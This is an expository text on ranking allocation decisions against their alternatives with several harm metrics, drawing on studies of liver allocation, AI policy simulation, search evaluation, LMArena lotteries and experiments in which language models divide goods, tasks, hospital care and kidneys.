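When a donated liver becomes available in the United States, the allocation rules determine how far it can travel. Offering it to the sickest patients anywhere in the country reduces regional inequality, but long journeys cost more and put the organ at risk. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, simulated seven kinds of rule with records of patients and donated livers from 2010 and 2011. One kind ranks most patients by

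score = medical urgency − λ × distance from the donor hospital.

The usual measure of urgency is MELD, a score for how severe a patient's liver disease is. With λ at zero, distance doesn't matter and the most urgent patient in the country comes first. As λ rises, nearby patients move up the list.

For each rule, Bertsimas and colleagues recorded the number of deaths and how much the typical MELD score at transplant varied between areas. A large variance means patients in some areas must become much sicker than patients elsewhere before they get a liver.

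*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules, identified the dominated ones, and left the choice among the others to policymakers. A rule that caused 20 more deaths a year than another but lowered the variance by five points would rank higher only if the evaluator considered a point of variance worse than four deaths.

This conflict depends on which allocation rules are compared. Members of the same team developed a machine-learning estimate of each patient's risk of dying or leaving the waiting list within three months. In simulations that kept the existing districts, using this estimate instead of MELD prevented an average of 418 deaths a year. Finding such an option can matter more than deciding how to weigh deaths against equality. A national overhaul of the allocation rules began in 2018, and *Reshaping National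 Organ Allocation Policy* describes a later tool for exploring such trade-offs.

In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) set the exchange rates first and then searched for the best packages of measures against three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had proposed the measures, such as requiring news publishers to disclose any use of AI in stories. The 31 measures against political manipulation alone make 2³¹, or more than two billion, possible packages.

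Each package's score was a weighted sum of its expected reduction in harm, its cost and its public support. The researchers judged the costs themselves and took public support from a survey. To estimate the reduction in harm, they had a language model rewrite short stories about the harm as if the package were in force. A model then rated how severe the harm was and how many people it affected in the original and rewritten stories.

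Barnett and colleagues searched with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the better packages found so far and makes small random changes to them. The table gives averages over the three harms.

| Weight on harm, cost and public support | Measures in the package | Fall in severity on a 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 11 | 1.76 |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 7 | 1.73 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 3 | 1.67 |
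| 50%, 25%, 25% | 5 | 1.58 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 2 | 1.42 |
| Equal | 1 | 1.28 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 2 | 1.19 |

The best package has anywhere from one to eleven measures, depending on the weights. But the packages with three measures reduce severity 95% as much as those with eleven. Someone who looked only at the winners would overestimate how much the weights affect the harm.

The formula tends to give shorter packages higher scores unless reducing harm has most of the weight, because it adds up the costs of the measures but averages their public support. Every extra measure adds to the total cost, and one that is less popular than the rest also lowers the average support.

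Some of the variation comes from the search. A genetic algorithm can settle on a package that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, and repeated runs with the same weights often ended with different packages. About two thirds of the packages it suggested were unique. Barnett and colleagues could separate this noise from the effect of the weights by using all seven sets of weights to rescore every package they found, without new simulations.

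Individual measures were more stable than whole packages. A requirement that technology companies disclose how they collect and use data appeared in 69% of the final packages against political manipulation. When cost had no weight, 67% of the runs included at least one measure that the researchers considered unworkable, such as a ban on using AI to misrepresent the facts.

The choice of metric also matters when the alternatives are AI systems themselves. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) ranked search engines and recommender systems by average score and by leximin. The search engines had entered 24 contests at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search technology. Each query or user corresponds to a party in a harm table, and a low score means the system served that query or user badly.

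Diaz compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau between the average and leximin rankings ranged from 0.21 in a 2021 document-search contest to 0.91 for a set of recommender systems. At 0.21, the two metrics order roughly 40% of pairs of systems differently, and at 0.91 about 4%. One search engine ranked sixth by the average fell to 36th under leximin, while another rose from 31st to ninth.

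Ranking systems by their worst score alone would have been almost useless. In a 2021 passage-search contest, 83% of the entries tied on it, because most systems fail completely on at least one query. Leximin avoids most of these ties but relies heavily on a few very hard queries. Diaz therefore suggests a smoothed version that compares averages of k neighboring scores, starting with the k lowest. Setting k to 1 gives leximin, and setting it to the number of queries gives the average.

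For language models, the alternatives can be mixtures of models as well as single ones. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses votes from LMArena, where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A maximal lottery gives each model a probability, so that a model drawn from it should win on average at least half of its comparisons with any rival. If one model beats every other, it gets a probability of 100%.

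In this set of votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the single winner, with a 100% share. Khalaf and colleagues then divided the votes into four groups by the language of the prompt and calculated a robust lottery, which makes the lowest win rate in any group as high as possible. The result was a mixture of four models.

| Model | Maximal lottery | Robust lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 36.3% |
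| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 29.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) | 0% | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 6.7% |

A smaller example in the same paper illustrates the difference with three models and two groups of users. Every majority is 80% to 20%. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers also prefer 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, but prefer 3 to 1.

If 51% of the votes come from English speakers, model 1 beats both rivals and gets all the probability in the maximal lottery. If only 49% do, model 3 narrowly beats model 1 overall, and models 1, 2 and 3 get 49.5%, 1% and 49.5%, although only 2% of the votes changed groups.

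A robust lottery that protects both groups picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third of the time, whatever the mix of users. In either group, it wins at least 40% of the time against any rival. Model 1 alone would win only 20% of its comparisons with model 3 among Spanish speakers.

When Khalaf and colleagues tested the lotteries on held-out votes, the robust ones did better for the worst-served groups but slightly worse for the best-served. A model can get a large share because it does well where the others do badly, even if it is weaker overall, so the shares are easy to misread as grades of overall quality.

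### What predicts disagreement

Two metrics are more likely to agree if they process the results in similar ways. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, study plans whose results depend on an uncertain future. A robustness metric combines a plan's results across many futures, much as the metrics for a harm table combine harms across parties. They break the calculation into three steps:

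1. Convert the results. An analyst can leave them alone, turn them into regrets, or mark each one as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. Choose which futures count, such as the worst one, the best one or all of them.
3. Combine what is left into one number, for example with an average or a measure of spread.

A difference in one step can change which option ranks first. Suppose a town can build a high or a low flood wall, and the total cost in millions of dollars depends on how bad the floods are.

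| | Mild floods | Moderate floods | Severe floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| High wall | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Low wall | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The high wall has the lower worst-case cost, $6 million against $7 million for the low wall. But its maximum regret is higher, $5 million against $1 million, because the town would have wasted $5 million if the floods were mild. Both metrics use each plan's worst number, so the rankings differ only because one metric measures cost and the other measures regret.

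According to McPhail and colleagues, Herman and colleagues found in 2015 that two metrics based on regret tended to agree with each other, although the choice among four metrics could significantly change the decision. Lempert and Collins found in 2007 that three quite different approaches gave similar results. McPhail and colleagues conclude that whether metrics agree depends on both the metrics and how the plans being compared perform. They tested this on Adelaide's water supply, a regulated lake in Italy and flood protection for an imaginary Dutch river.

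*How robust is a robust policy?* compares five metrics on policies for Europe's energy transition and recommends using several. It found that reporting a policy's average performance separately from the spread around that average was especially useful, because combining them into a single number hides the trade-off.

An option's worst-group harm is its average harm plus the gap between the worst and the average. Ranking by average harm and ranking by worst-group harm therefore put two options in opposite orders only if the option with the lower average has the larger gap, and the gaps differ by more than the averages do. In the town, (2,0,2) has an average harm of 0.47 and a gap of 0.53, while (1,2,1) has an average of 0.50 and a gap of 0.20. The gaps differ by 0.33 and the averages by 0.03, so (2,0,2) has the lower average harm but the higher worst-group harm.

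Inequality alone therefore doesn't make the two metrics disagree. If every option is equally unequal, the gaps are the same and the metrics agree. They can also agree when inequality is extreme, because one enormous harm dominates both the average and the maximum. That is probably why the two kinds of regret led to such similar climate policies. It may also help explain why Abhishek and colleagues ranked language models in nearly the same order whether they averaged each model's risk over its worst 5% of prompts or over all prompts.

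If every party prefers the same option, that option has the lowest sum, and nothing beats it on the worst case or under leximin. Khalaf and colleagues prove a similar result for lotteries. A model that beats every rival in every group gets 100% of the probability in both the robust and maximal lotteries. A model gets none in the robust lottery if some other model does better against every opponent in every group.

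In the LMArena votes, two language groups drawn at random disagreed 42% to 47% of the time about which model was better in each of the five most disputed pairs. Claude Opus 4 Thinking, for instance, was stronger overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini was much more popular in languages other than English.

Before choosing a metric, an evaluator can check for conflict between the parties by calculating how their results correlate across the options. In the town, the numbers of generators at any two sites have a correlation of −0.5. That is the lowest correlation all three pairs can have at once, so the metrics' disagreement is not surprising.

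If every harm is either 0 or 1, the sum and leximin both count the harmed parties, so they rank the options identically. Diaz tested this with one set of search engines by rounding their scores more and more coarsely, and the two rankings converged.

The rounding has to be severe to have much effect. One of Diaz's measures, the share of relevant pages among the first ten results, can take only 11 values. For the same search engines, Kendall's tau between the average and leximin rankings was 0.53 on this measure, only slightly higher than the 0.47 on a much finer measure. All 110 systems tied on their worst score.

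Agreement between metrics is not reassuring when it comes from coarse scores. An evaluator who recorded only whether each person in the town suffered harm would count an evacuation the same as a death. The sum and leximin would then agree because the table no longer included the difference in severity that had led them to different rankings.

Two metrics can also produce the same ranking for purely mathematical reasons. Diaz examines a measure from financial risk modeling that gives more weight to queries where a search engine does worse than a rival than to queries where it does better. If the evaluator compares the two systems in both directions and subtracts one result from the other, the extra weight only multiplies the difference between their averages, so the ranking is always the same as under the plain average.

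A dominated option can't have the lowest sum, so the number of undominated options limits how many options can win as the weights in the sum change. If one option dominates all the others, it wins whatever the weights are.

Adding parties usually increases the number of undominated options. Suppose there are 1,000 options and the harm to each party is random and independent of the harm to the others. On average, about seven options are undominated with two parties and about 29 with three. With a million options, these averages rise only to about 14 and 104. A fixed supply makes the parties' interests conflict far more often than they would by chance, which is why all 15 options in the town are undominated.

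This number is only an upper limit, because an option can be undominated and still be terrible. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates the other if the evaluator scores the two goals separately, but hardly anyone would find the choice difficult. It is more useful to count the options that win under some metric people would seriously defend. In the town, only two of the 15 ever rank first as the metric varies across power means from the plain average to the worst case.

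## What related evaluations show about language models

Researchers have asked language models to divide goods, assign work, share out hospital care and choose who gets a kidney. Four of these studies reach conflicting conclusions about how the models allocate. One describes most models as utilitarian, while another finds that two models usually pick an equal split from a menu, even when another option would give everyone more. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the studies set the task and measured the result.

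None of the four studies reports where a model's choice ranks among all the feasible options under several metrics. Two publish enough data to work out part of such a ranking for an example. All the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better, especially where the older ones made arithmetic mistakes.

### Dividing four goods among three people

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe. In each problem, two or three people place different values on several goods that can't be split. The model decides who gets each good, and it can throw goods away. Hosseini and Khanna asked for the fairest allocation and told the models that there were no correct or incorrect answers. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

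One problem has four goods and three people.

| | Good A | Good B | Good C | Good D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 47 | 45 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 45 | 5 | 48 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 23 | 25 | 32 | 20 |

Each person's values add up to 100, so the utilities are already range-scaled, from 0 for someone who gets nothing to 100 for someone who gets everything.

The two allocations people chose most often tied at 26% each. One gives all three recipients a utility of 45. The other gives them 47, 48 and 43 and is envy-free, meaning no recipient would rather have someone else's share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the envy-free allocation 77% of the time, and it was also GPT-4o's most common choice, at 29%. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro most often chose the allocation with the highest total utility, which gives the recipients 47, 93 and 20.

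The other problems showed a similar difference. Across all ten problems, 31% of people's answers had the smallest possible gap between the best-off and worst-off person, compared with 7% to 9% of each model's answers. The models chose the highest total more often, in 17% to 36% of their answers, compared with 12% of people's.

Hosseini and Khanna check whether each answer is the best possible allocation by several standards, but they don't report where the other answers rank. This problem has only 4⁴ = 256 possible allocations, because each of the four goods can go to any of three people or to nobody. The table ranks four of them by total utility and by the utility of the worst-off person, which correspond to summed harm and worst-group harm.

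| Utilities of persons 1, 2 and 3 | Percentile, total | Regret, total | Percentile, worst-off | Regret, worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47, 93, 20 | 100 | 0 | 94 | 25 |
| 47, 45, 52 | 99 | 16 | 100 | 0 |
| 47, 48, 43 | 97 | 22 | 99 | 2 |
| 45, 45, 45 | 95 | 25 | 100 | 0 |

All the percentiles are at least 94 because most of the 256 possible allocations are bad. In 196 of them, at least one person gets nothing. The regrets are more informative. Llama's usual answer beats or ties with nearly every allocation, but it leaves the worst-off person 25 points below what was possible.

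Only 44 of the 256 allocations are undominated. The equal split is not one of them, because the allocation in the second row gives two people more and nobody less. If the evaluator ranks the choices among those 44, Llama's usual answer is at the 86th percentile for the worst-off person, and Claude's is at the 83rd percentile for the total.

The second allocation has the third-highest total of all 256 and ties for the best result for the worst-off person, but only 13% of people chose it and it was no model's most common answer. One possible reason is that it isn't envy-free, since person 2 would rather have person 3's share. A study that only counts how often models agree with people would not show that both groups mostly passed over an option that does well on both metrics.

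### Unwilling or unable to find an equal split?

The models may have rarely chosen equal splits because of their values or because they couldn't find them. Hosseini and Khanna tested this by telling the models what to look for. In the four-goods problem, the models found the equal split in 0% to 13% of their answers when the prompt asked for everyone to have the same utility. When it asked for the highest total utility, GPT-4o succeeded 39% of the time and the other three models 77% to 96%.

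An equal split is harder to find than the highest total, because it requires comparing whole combinations of goods, while the highest total comes from giving each good to whoever values it most. In their explanations, the models often described handing out the goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, and some explanations contained errors, such as misjudging which of two values was larger. An evaluator would be wrong to infer from these answers that the models didn't care about equality, because the failure was in their search for an equal split.

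The models rarely proposed an equal split even when they had money to distribute, which might have made equality easier to reach because money can be divided as finely as needed. In one problem with three goods and five units of money, exactly one undominated allocation gave everyone 45 without wasting anything. 55% of people proposed it, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's responses and 2% of Gemini's. The other two models never proposed it. If the money is divided only into whole units, there are 64 ways to place the goods and 56 ways to hand out or hold back the money, for a total of 3,584 options. A computer can quickly list them all, but a model working in prose can easily miss the one equal split.

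### Picking from a menu

The results changed when the researchers supplied a menu of four or five allocations, mostly taken from people's most common answers. GPT-4o now picked the equal split more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still almost never picked it.

In two of the problems, GPT-4o and Claude chose the equal split more than 80% of the time even though another option on the same menu dominated it. One of these menus offered utilities of 45 each or of 52, 48 and 51. The second option gives every person more, and of all 4,096 possible allocations it has the highest total and the best result for the worst-off person. No metric that counts only how well each person does could rank the equal split higher. Choosing the equal split makes sense only for someone who values equality enough to accept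 making everyone worse off.

People sometimes chose dominated options too. In the other problem, 33% of people chose the equal split, the most common answer, although an alternative gave everyone more. So a model can match people's answers better by choosing a dominated option more often.

Another menu for the four-goods problem contained only unequal allocations. GPT-4o picked the one with the smallest gap 89% of the time, and Claude did so 73% of the time. That allocation gives the three people utilities of 45, 45 and 25 and throws good D away. The next option on the menu is identical except that person 1 gets good D, which raises their utility to 48. Both models therefore usually preferred to waste good D rather than let one person have slightly more.

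A menu also changes the meaning of a rank. On the first menu for the four-goods problem, the equal split has the fourth-highest total of five options, so its percentile is 25, but among all 256 allocations its percentile is 95. The menu contains only popular answers, so it omits almost all the allocations with lower totals than the equal split.

### Assigning work to unequal workers

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had language models allocate work instead of goods. Each model manages 12 workers, which are smaller language models of varying ability. It receives 50 questions, one at a time, and assigns each to a worker. If the worker gets a question wrong, the manager can reassign it, so a full run takes about 100 turns. The researchers built 63 sequences of 50 questions and grouped the questions so that the same workers would tend to do well throughout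 a sequence.

The benchmark treats each assignment as a benefit to the worker, like a paid job. Two measures then pull in opposite directions:

efficiency = correct answers / total cost

fairness = 1 − Gini index of the number of tasks each worker received

Shi and colleagues tested 20 models and four simple rules. The cost depends on how much text the workers produce. The overall score multiplies efficiency by fairness, so, like the Nash product, it needs no exchange rate between them.

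| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: worker with the fewest tasks so far | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: workers with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Rule: random worker | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
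| Rule: one of the six workers with the best returns | 0.53 | 34.3 | 17.0 |

Fifteen of the 20 models scored below random assignment. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency and accept severe inequality for the sake of productivity. Their results show the inequality more clearly than the productivity. Every model was less fair than random assignment, but none had an efficiency above 69.5, while the rule that followed past returns reached 122.2. GPT-5-High was far less fair than the rule that shared tasks equally, and only slightly more efficient.

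The models' trust in the wrong information may better explain part of the inequality. Each worker started with a public rating of its general ability. The models at the top of the usual chatbot rankings tended to keep assigning tasks according to these ratings, even when the results didn't justify it. DeepSeek-V3 and some other high scorers paid more attention to results. Favoring highly rated workers who don't perform better creates inequality without serving utilitarian aims.

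The setup may also have made it hard for the models to learn which workers were good. The researchers included only the last three turns of history to keep the prompts short, while the simple rules always used up-to-date totals for every worker.

The choice of formula can change which of the top five models leads this leaderboard, but no metric that rewards only fairness and efficiency would put one of the bottom 15 first. Each of those 15 is, on average, both less fair and less efficient than at least one of the top five. Among the top five, Kimi-K2 is the fairest, Hunyuan-TurboS is the most efficient, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 ranks first when the two scores are multiplied.

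Shi and colleagues compare each model's decisions with those of the four rules and the other models, not with all possible assignments. Even without retries, there are 12⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁵³, ways to assign 50 tasks to 12 workers, which is too many to list. But the researchers could easily sample them, because they had already recorded how every worker did on every task and what it cost. A few thousand random assignments per sequence would let them report a percentile for each model.

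The random rule's score of 27.6 roughly estimates the score of an average assignment. The best possible score is unknown, but it must be at least the 36.5 that the equal-sharing rule achieved. On a scale where a random choice scores 0 and the best choice scores 1, DeepSeek-V3-0324's score of 30.1 therefore converts to at most about (30.1 − 27.6) / (36.5 − 27.6), or 0.28.

### Sharing care among eight patients

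In both of those studies, one model made the decisions. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two models debate how a hospital should divide intensive care beds, ventilators, two medicines, nursing hours and surgical slots among eight patients. One model received passages from a philosopher such as Mill or Rawls to steer it towards an ethical framework. Its opponent was either an ordinary model or one instructed to favor patients by race, sex, age and wealth. The researchers ran 600 three-round debates using Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

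The basic unit of benefit is the share of a patient's listed needs that the allocation meets. Six metrics build on it or on nursing hours:

- expected survival, which weights each patient's share by their chance of survival and adds the results up
- the lowest share any patient gets
- the variance of the shares
- the Gini index of nursing hours
- expected survival with extra weight for socially disadvantaged patients
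- the sum of the shares with extra weight for vulnerable patients.

When steered agents debated an ordinary opponent, the one given utilitarian reading did not average best on expected survival, and the one given Rawls did not average best for the worst-off patient, though their reading might suggest they would.

| Framework | Expected survival (higher is better) | Lowest share of needs met (higher is better) | Gini index of nursing hours (lower is better) |
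|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.17 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Egalitarian | 5.11 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Rawlsian | 4.94 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Prioritarian | **5.54** | **0.74** | 0.23 |
| Care ethics | 5.40 | 0.70 | **0.13** |

Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models have a built-in leaning towards prioritarianism. The way the metrics are calculated could also explain the results. A need counts as fully met if the patient gets any amount at all, so one hour of nursing scores the same as twelve. An agent that gives everyone a little of everything will therefore do well on several metrics at once, regardless of which philosophy it has read.

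In the example group, five patients need an ICU bed and there are three beds. There are exactly enough ventilators and surgical slots, and everyone who needs medicine or nursing can have some, so the only conflict the metrics can measure is over which two patients go without a bed. There are ten ways to choose those two, and therefore only ten undominated patterns of needs met, even though the nursing hours can be divided in countless ways.

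Of these ten, the pattern that does best for the worst-off patient denies beds to a 78-year-old woman with cancer and a 41-year-old man with respiratory failure. Each has four listed needs, so losing the bed still leaves three quarters of them met. The other three candidates each have three needs, so losing a bed would leave two thirds met. The same pattern also has the lowest variance and the largest sum of shares. It wins because these two patients have longer lists of needs, regardless of how much they need the beds. A full list of options would have made this flaw in the measure easy to spot.

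The six metrics score each allocation without ranking it against the alternatives. The main comparison is between the two debaters. When the opponent was biased, the Rawlsian agent's lowest share fell from 0.67 to 0.59, and the biased agent's own allocations averaged 0.06. Chaki and colleagues argue that fairness can emerge from debate, because the final allocation sometimes met standards that neither agent's first proposal had met.

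The one debate they print in full had the opposite result, as they acknowledge. The utilitarian agent's first plan met at least half of each patient's needs, but by the third round the minimum had fallen to a quarter. The two agents' final plans also used 50 and 53 units of a medicine when the hospital had only 45, so neither plan would appear on a list of feasible options.

### Choosing between two kidney patients

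In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used the fewest possible options, a choice between two patients for one kidney. They compared nine models with people who had faced the same choices in earlier studies.

In one test, patients were either 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. These three attributes make eight possible patients and 28 pairs. The researchers showed every pair to 289 people and showed it 30 times to each model. They then ranked the eight patients by how often each won.

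The models and the people agreed on the top two and bottom two patients, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because in 19 of the 28 pairs one patient is at least as well placed on every attribute and better on at least one. Only the other nine pairs require trading one attribute against another.

The differences appeared in those trade-offs. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but they would choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had also had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the other attributes were. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. These models in effect used a lexical ordering without being instructed to.

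Another set of cases came from a study designed to divide opinion and used a wider range of attributes. The models matched people closely when one patient was better in every respect. When the attributes conflicted, most models often chose a different patient from the one most people had chosen. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list.

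Each model's answers also varied much less than people's did. In a set of 14 choices, 17% of people's answers went against the majority. Each model answered the set 60 times, and between 0.2% and 6% of its answers differed from its usual choice. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because it compares repeated answers from one model with answers from many different people. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a hospital that used one model for every case would get that model's narrow range of answers.

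When a coin toss was added to the options, people used it regularly across the cases, but most models hardly ever did. In the ranking method, a coin toss counts as a lottery like the one in the town. If both patients have the same amount to lose, a model that never tosses a coin does no worse on expected summed harm but ranks last on expected worst-group harm.

The researchers also trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58% of people's later choices before training and 77% after, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. Training also led the models to toss a coin for some decisions, but more than 60% of their tosses came where the person had made a firm choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed one.

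### Utilitarian in one study, egalitarian in another

The comparisons in these studies differ as much as the tasks do.

| Study | What the model's choice is compared with | Size of the full list |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Khanna | People's answers, and the best allocation by each standard | 256 for four goods and three people |
| Shi and colleagues | Four simple rules and the other models | About 9 × 10⁵³ per sequence, without retries |
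| Chaki and colleagues | The other debater's allocation | 10 undominated patterns of needs met in the example |
| Dickerson and colleagues | People's choices between the same two patients | 2, or 3 with a coin toss |

The choice of task affects the results because some goals are easier to reach than others. A model that hands out goods one by one will often reach the highest total without aiming for it. Offering a menu also affects the results, because the model no longer has to search for an allocation itself. GPT-4o appeared egalitarian when it could pick the equal split from a menu instead of having to find it.

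Wording alone can reverse the result. Hosseini and Khanna also asked for the "most desirable" allocation, or simply "an allocation", instead of the "fairest" one. In three problems where a single allocation has the highest total, including the one with four goods, all four models then gave that allocation most often. The prompt in the hospital debates names an ethical framework, while the prompt in the kidney study asks only which patient should get the organ, so there is little reason to expect the same values to show up in both.

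Even "equality" means different things in these studies. Hosseini and Khanna compare how much people value what they get, Shi and colleagues count tasks, and the Gini index in the hospital study covers only nursing hours. In the four-goods example, counting goods the way Shi and colleagues count tasks can give very different results from comparing utilities. The equal split of 45 each, the envy-free allocation and the one that gives the three people 47, 93 and 20 all give one person two goods and the others one each. All three therefore have the same fairness score, 0.83, although the gaps in utility are 0, 5 and 73. An allocation that throws away good D and gives each person one of the other goods gets a perfect score.

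None of these studies supports a claim as broad as "language models are utilitarian". A narrower claim, such as "GPT-4o usually picks the equal split from a menu of four or five", holds up better, but only for the wording and order the researchers used.

### Order and wording

The order in which a problem lists people or goods has no moral significance, but it can have a large effect on a model's answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's usual answer to the four-goods problem fell from 77% of its answers to about 4% when Hosseini and Khanna listed the three people in a different order. Llama's fell from 62% to about 11% when they reordered the goods. When they changed both orders at once, Claude's usual answer fell by only one percentage point, so an evaluator who tests a single reordering can easily miss the effect.

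The answer format also affects which option models choose. The researchers normally let a model answer freely and then asked it to restate its choice in a fixed format. When they asked for the fixed format straight away, the most common answer changed in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o, five for Llama, six for Gemini and seven for Claude. They suspect that filling in a recipient for each good on a list encourages models to look for the best recipient for each good separately.

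Answers in the fixed format also became more uniform, which could give false confidence. Gemini gave the same allocation 99 times out of 100 in one problem with six goods. After the researchers reordered the goods, it gave that allocation seven times.

Making the model one of the recipients had mixed effects. GPT-4o's most common answer to the four-goods problem gave person 3 a utility of 43 when it was a bystander and 52 when it played person 3. Gemini gave itself less when it played person 2. It discarded a good worth 45 to that person, which lowered the person's utility from the usual 93 to 48. In Herreiner and Puppe's original study, people's answers did not change significantly when they had a stake.

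Changes to the prompt shifted both fairness and efficiency in the work-assignment benchmark. When the prompt allowed only one sentence of reasoning, DeepSeek-V3's fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. Threatening penalties for inequality raised fairness by an average of 0.08 across ten models and lowered efficiency by about 6. Claude Sonnet 4 changed the most, with its fairness rising from 0.49 to 0.72. Appeals to fairness as a value had much weaker effects.

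Dickerson and colleagues tried several replacements for the coin toss, including "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". Most models rarely chose any of them, but the wording mattered for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. An evaluator who tested only one wording could have misjudged how often these two models decline to choose.

Because of these effects, repeated runs must also vary the order and wording. If a model gives an answer in 77 of 100 runs, the usual margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. But that margin covers only the randomness of the model's output for one fixed prompt. It doesn't account for the drop to 4% that a different order would produce. Running the same prompt 10,000 times would shrink the margin but leave the figure just as misleading.

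Four goods and three people can be listed in 24 × 6 = 144 orders. Drawing a new order at random for each of the 100 runs averages over the orders without adding runs. Wordings are harder to sample because nobody can list them all, so the evaluator can write several with the same meaning and report the percentile and regret for each. The evaluator should not average results for "fairest" and "most desirable" together, since they may be different requests.

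## What a good rank says about an AI's judgement

If an AI system ranks near the top in case after case, however the evaluator orders or words the prompt, this shows that it picks options that do little harm, as measured by one metric, from one list of options. This is a narrower finding than good judgment, and critics can challenge each step in an argument from the first to the second.

### An answer key by another name

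When an evaluator ranks a decision against its alternatives, the option that scores best on the chosen metric works just like a gold label, even though no panel was asked for one. The decision's percentile is partial credit for coming close to that option. An evaluator who ranks the town's options by summed harm has in effect decided that (2,0,2) is the correct answer.

The objection is right if the evaluator reports only one metric. Even then, the key comes from a rule that anyone can read, apply to a new case and dispute, which is harder to do with a panel's verdict. The evaluator can answer the objection more fully by reporting several metrics along with a dominance check, so that no option counts as correct merely because one metric ranks it first.

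The dominance check is not enough on its own. Some economists of the 1930s relied on it to avoid weighing one person's gain against another's, as Manski recounts in *What is the general Welfare?* (2025). In an earlier draft, Manski reports the main criticism, that the check could settle very few questions about real policies. It doesn't narrow the choice in the town, because all 15 options are undominated.

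The evaluator can get further by running the same check on the metrics instead of the parties, using summed harm, worst-group harm and the lexical ordering that starts with deaths. For ten of the 15 options, some alternative does at least as well on all three metrics and better on at least one. For example, (3,1,0) ties with (4,0,0) on the first two metrics and does worse on the third. The other five options are (4,0,0), (3,0,1), (2,1,1), (2,0,2) and (1,2,1). An AI system that picks one of these five has made a defensible choice, much as Snoswell and colleagues want verdicts to fall within acceptable bounds. The option's percentiles on the three metrics show what the system gave up by choosing it.

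Choosing which metrics to include still involves a value judgment. A lexical ordering that put evacuations first would rank (0,4,0), one of the ten rejected options, at the top. People who disagree about the answer may find it easier to agree on which metrics to consider, but this isn't guaranteed.

### What a harm table leaves out

Suppose the town once promised the housing estate a generator in any blackout, in return for letting a power line cross the residents' land. Choosing (2,0,2) would break that promise, but its row in the harm table would stay the same. The table also doesn't show whether the residents agreed to leave or anyone asked them.

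The evaluator can respond by ruling out options that break the promise or by adding the broken promise to the table as another harm. Economists have disagreed in a similar way about the principle that taxes should treat identical people identically. Manski cites a textbook in which Atkinson and Stiglitz identify three readings of this principle. It could follow from maximizing welfare, be a separate principle to balance against welfare, or limit which taxes a government may use.

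Treating the promise as a limit removes the five options that give the estate nothing. If the scales stay fixed, (2,1,1), (1,2,1) and (1,1,2) then tie for the lowest summed harm, at 1.5. But a limit applies whatever the consequences, so the town would have to keep its promise even if fifty people would die as a result. Limits can also conflict. If the town had promised two generators to each site, no option would be left. Manski complains that philosophers who put rights ahead of consequences seldom say which right comes first when two conflict.

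Treating the broken promise as a harm restores the sense of proportion. (2,0,2) no longer has the lowest sum once the broken promise counts for more than 0.1, which is as much as one death or $5 million. But someone then has to decide how much a broken promise counts, and people who take promises seriously may feel that putting a number on them misses the point.

Fair procedure is harder to add, because an option usually specifies who gets what, not how the system decided. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney and one is the deciding official's cousin, the official could toss a coin that happens to favor the cousin, or could choose the cousin without tossing one. Both decisions are in the same row of the table, so they get the same rank.

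The evaluator could list the coin toss as a separate option, but would then have to decide what equal treatment requires. Manski distinguishes between giving people equal chances before a random draw and treating them equally after it. Americans with identical incomes, deductions and exemptions must pay the same federal income tax, so an equal chance of a low tax bill would not be enough. But the United States has used lotteries to choose people for jury service, tax audits and the Vietnam draft.

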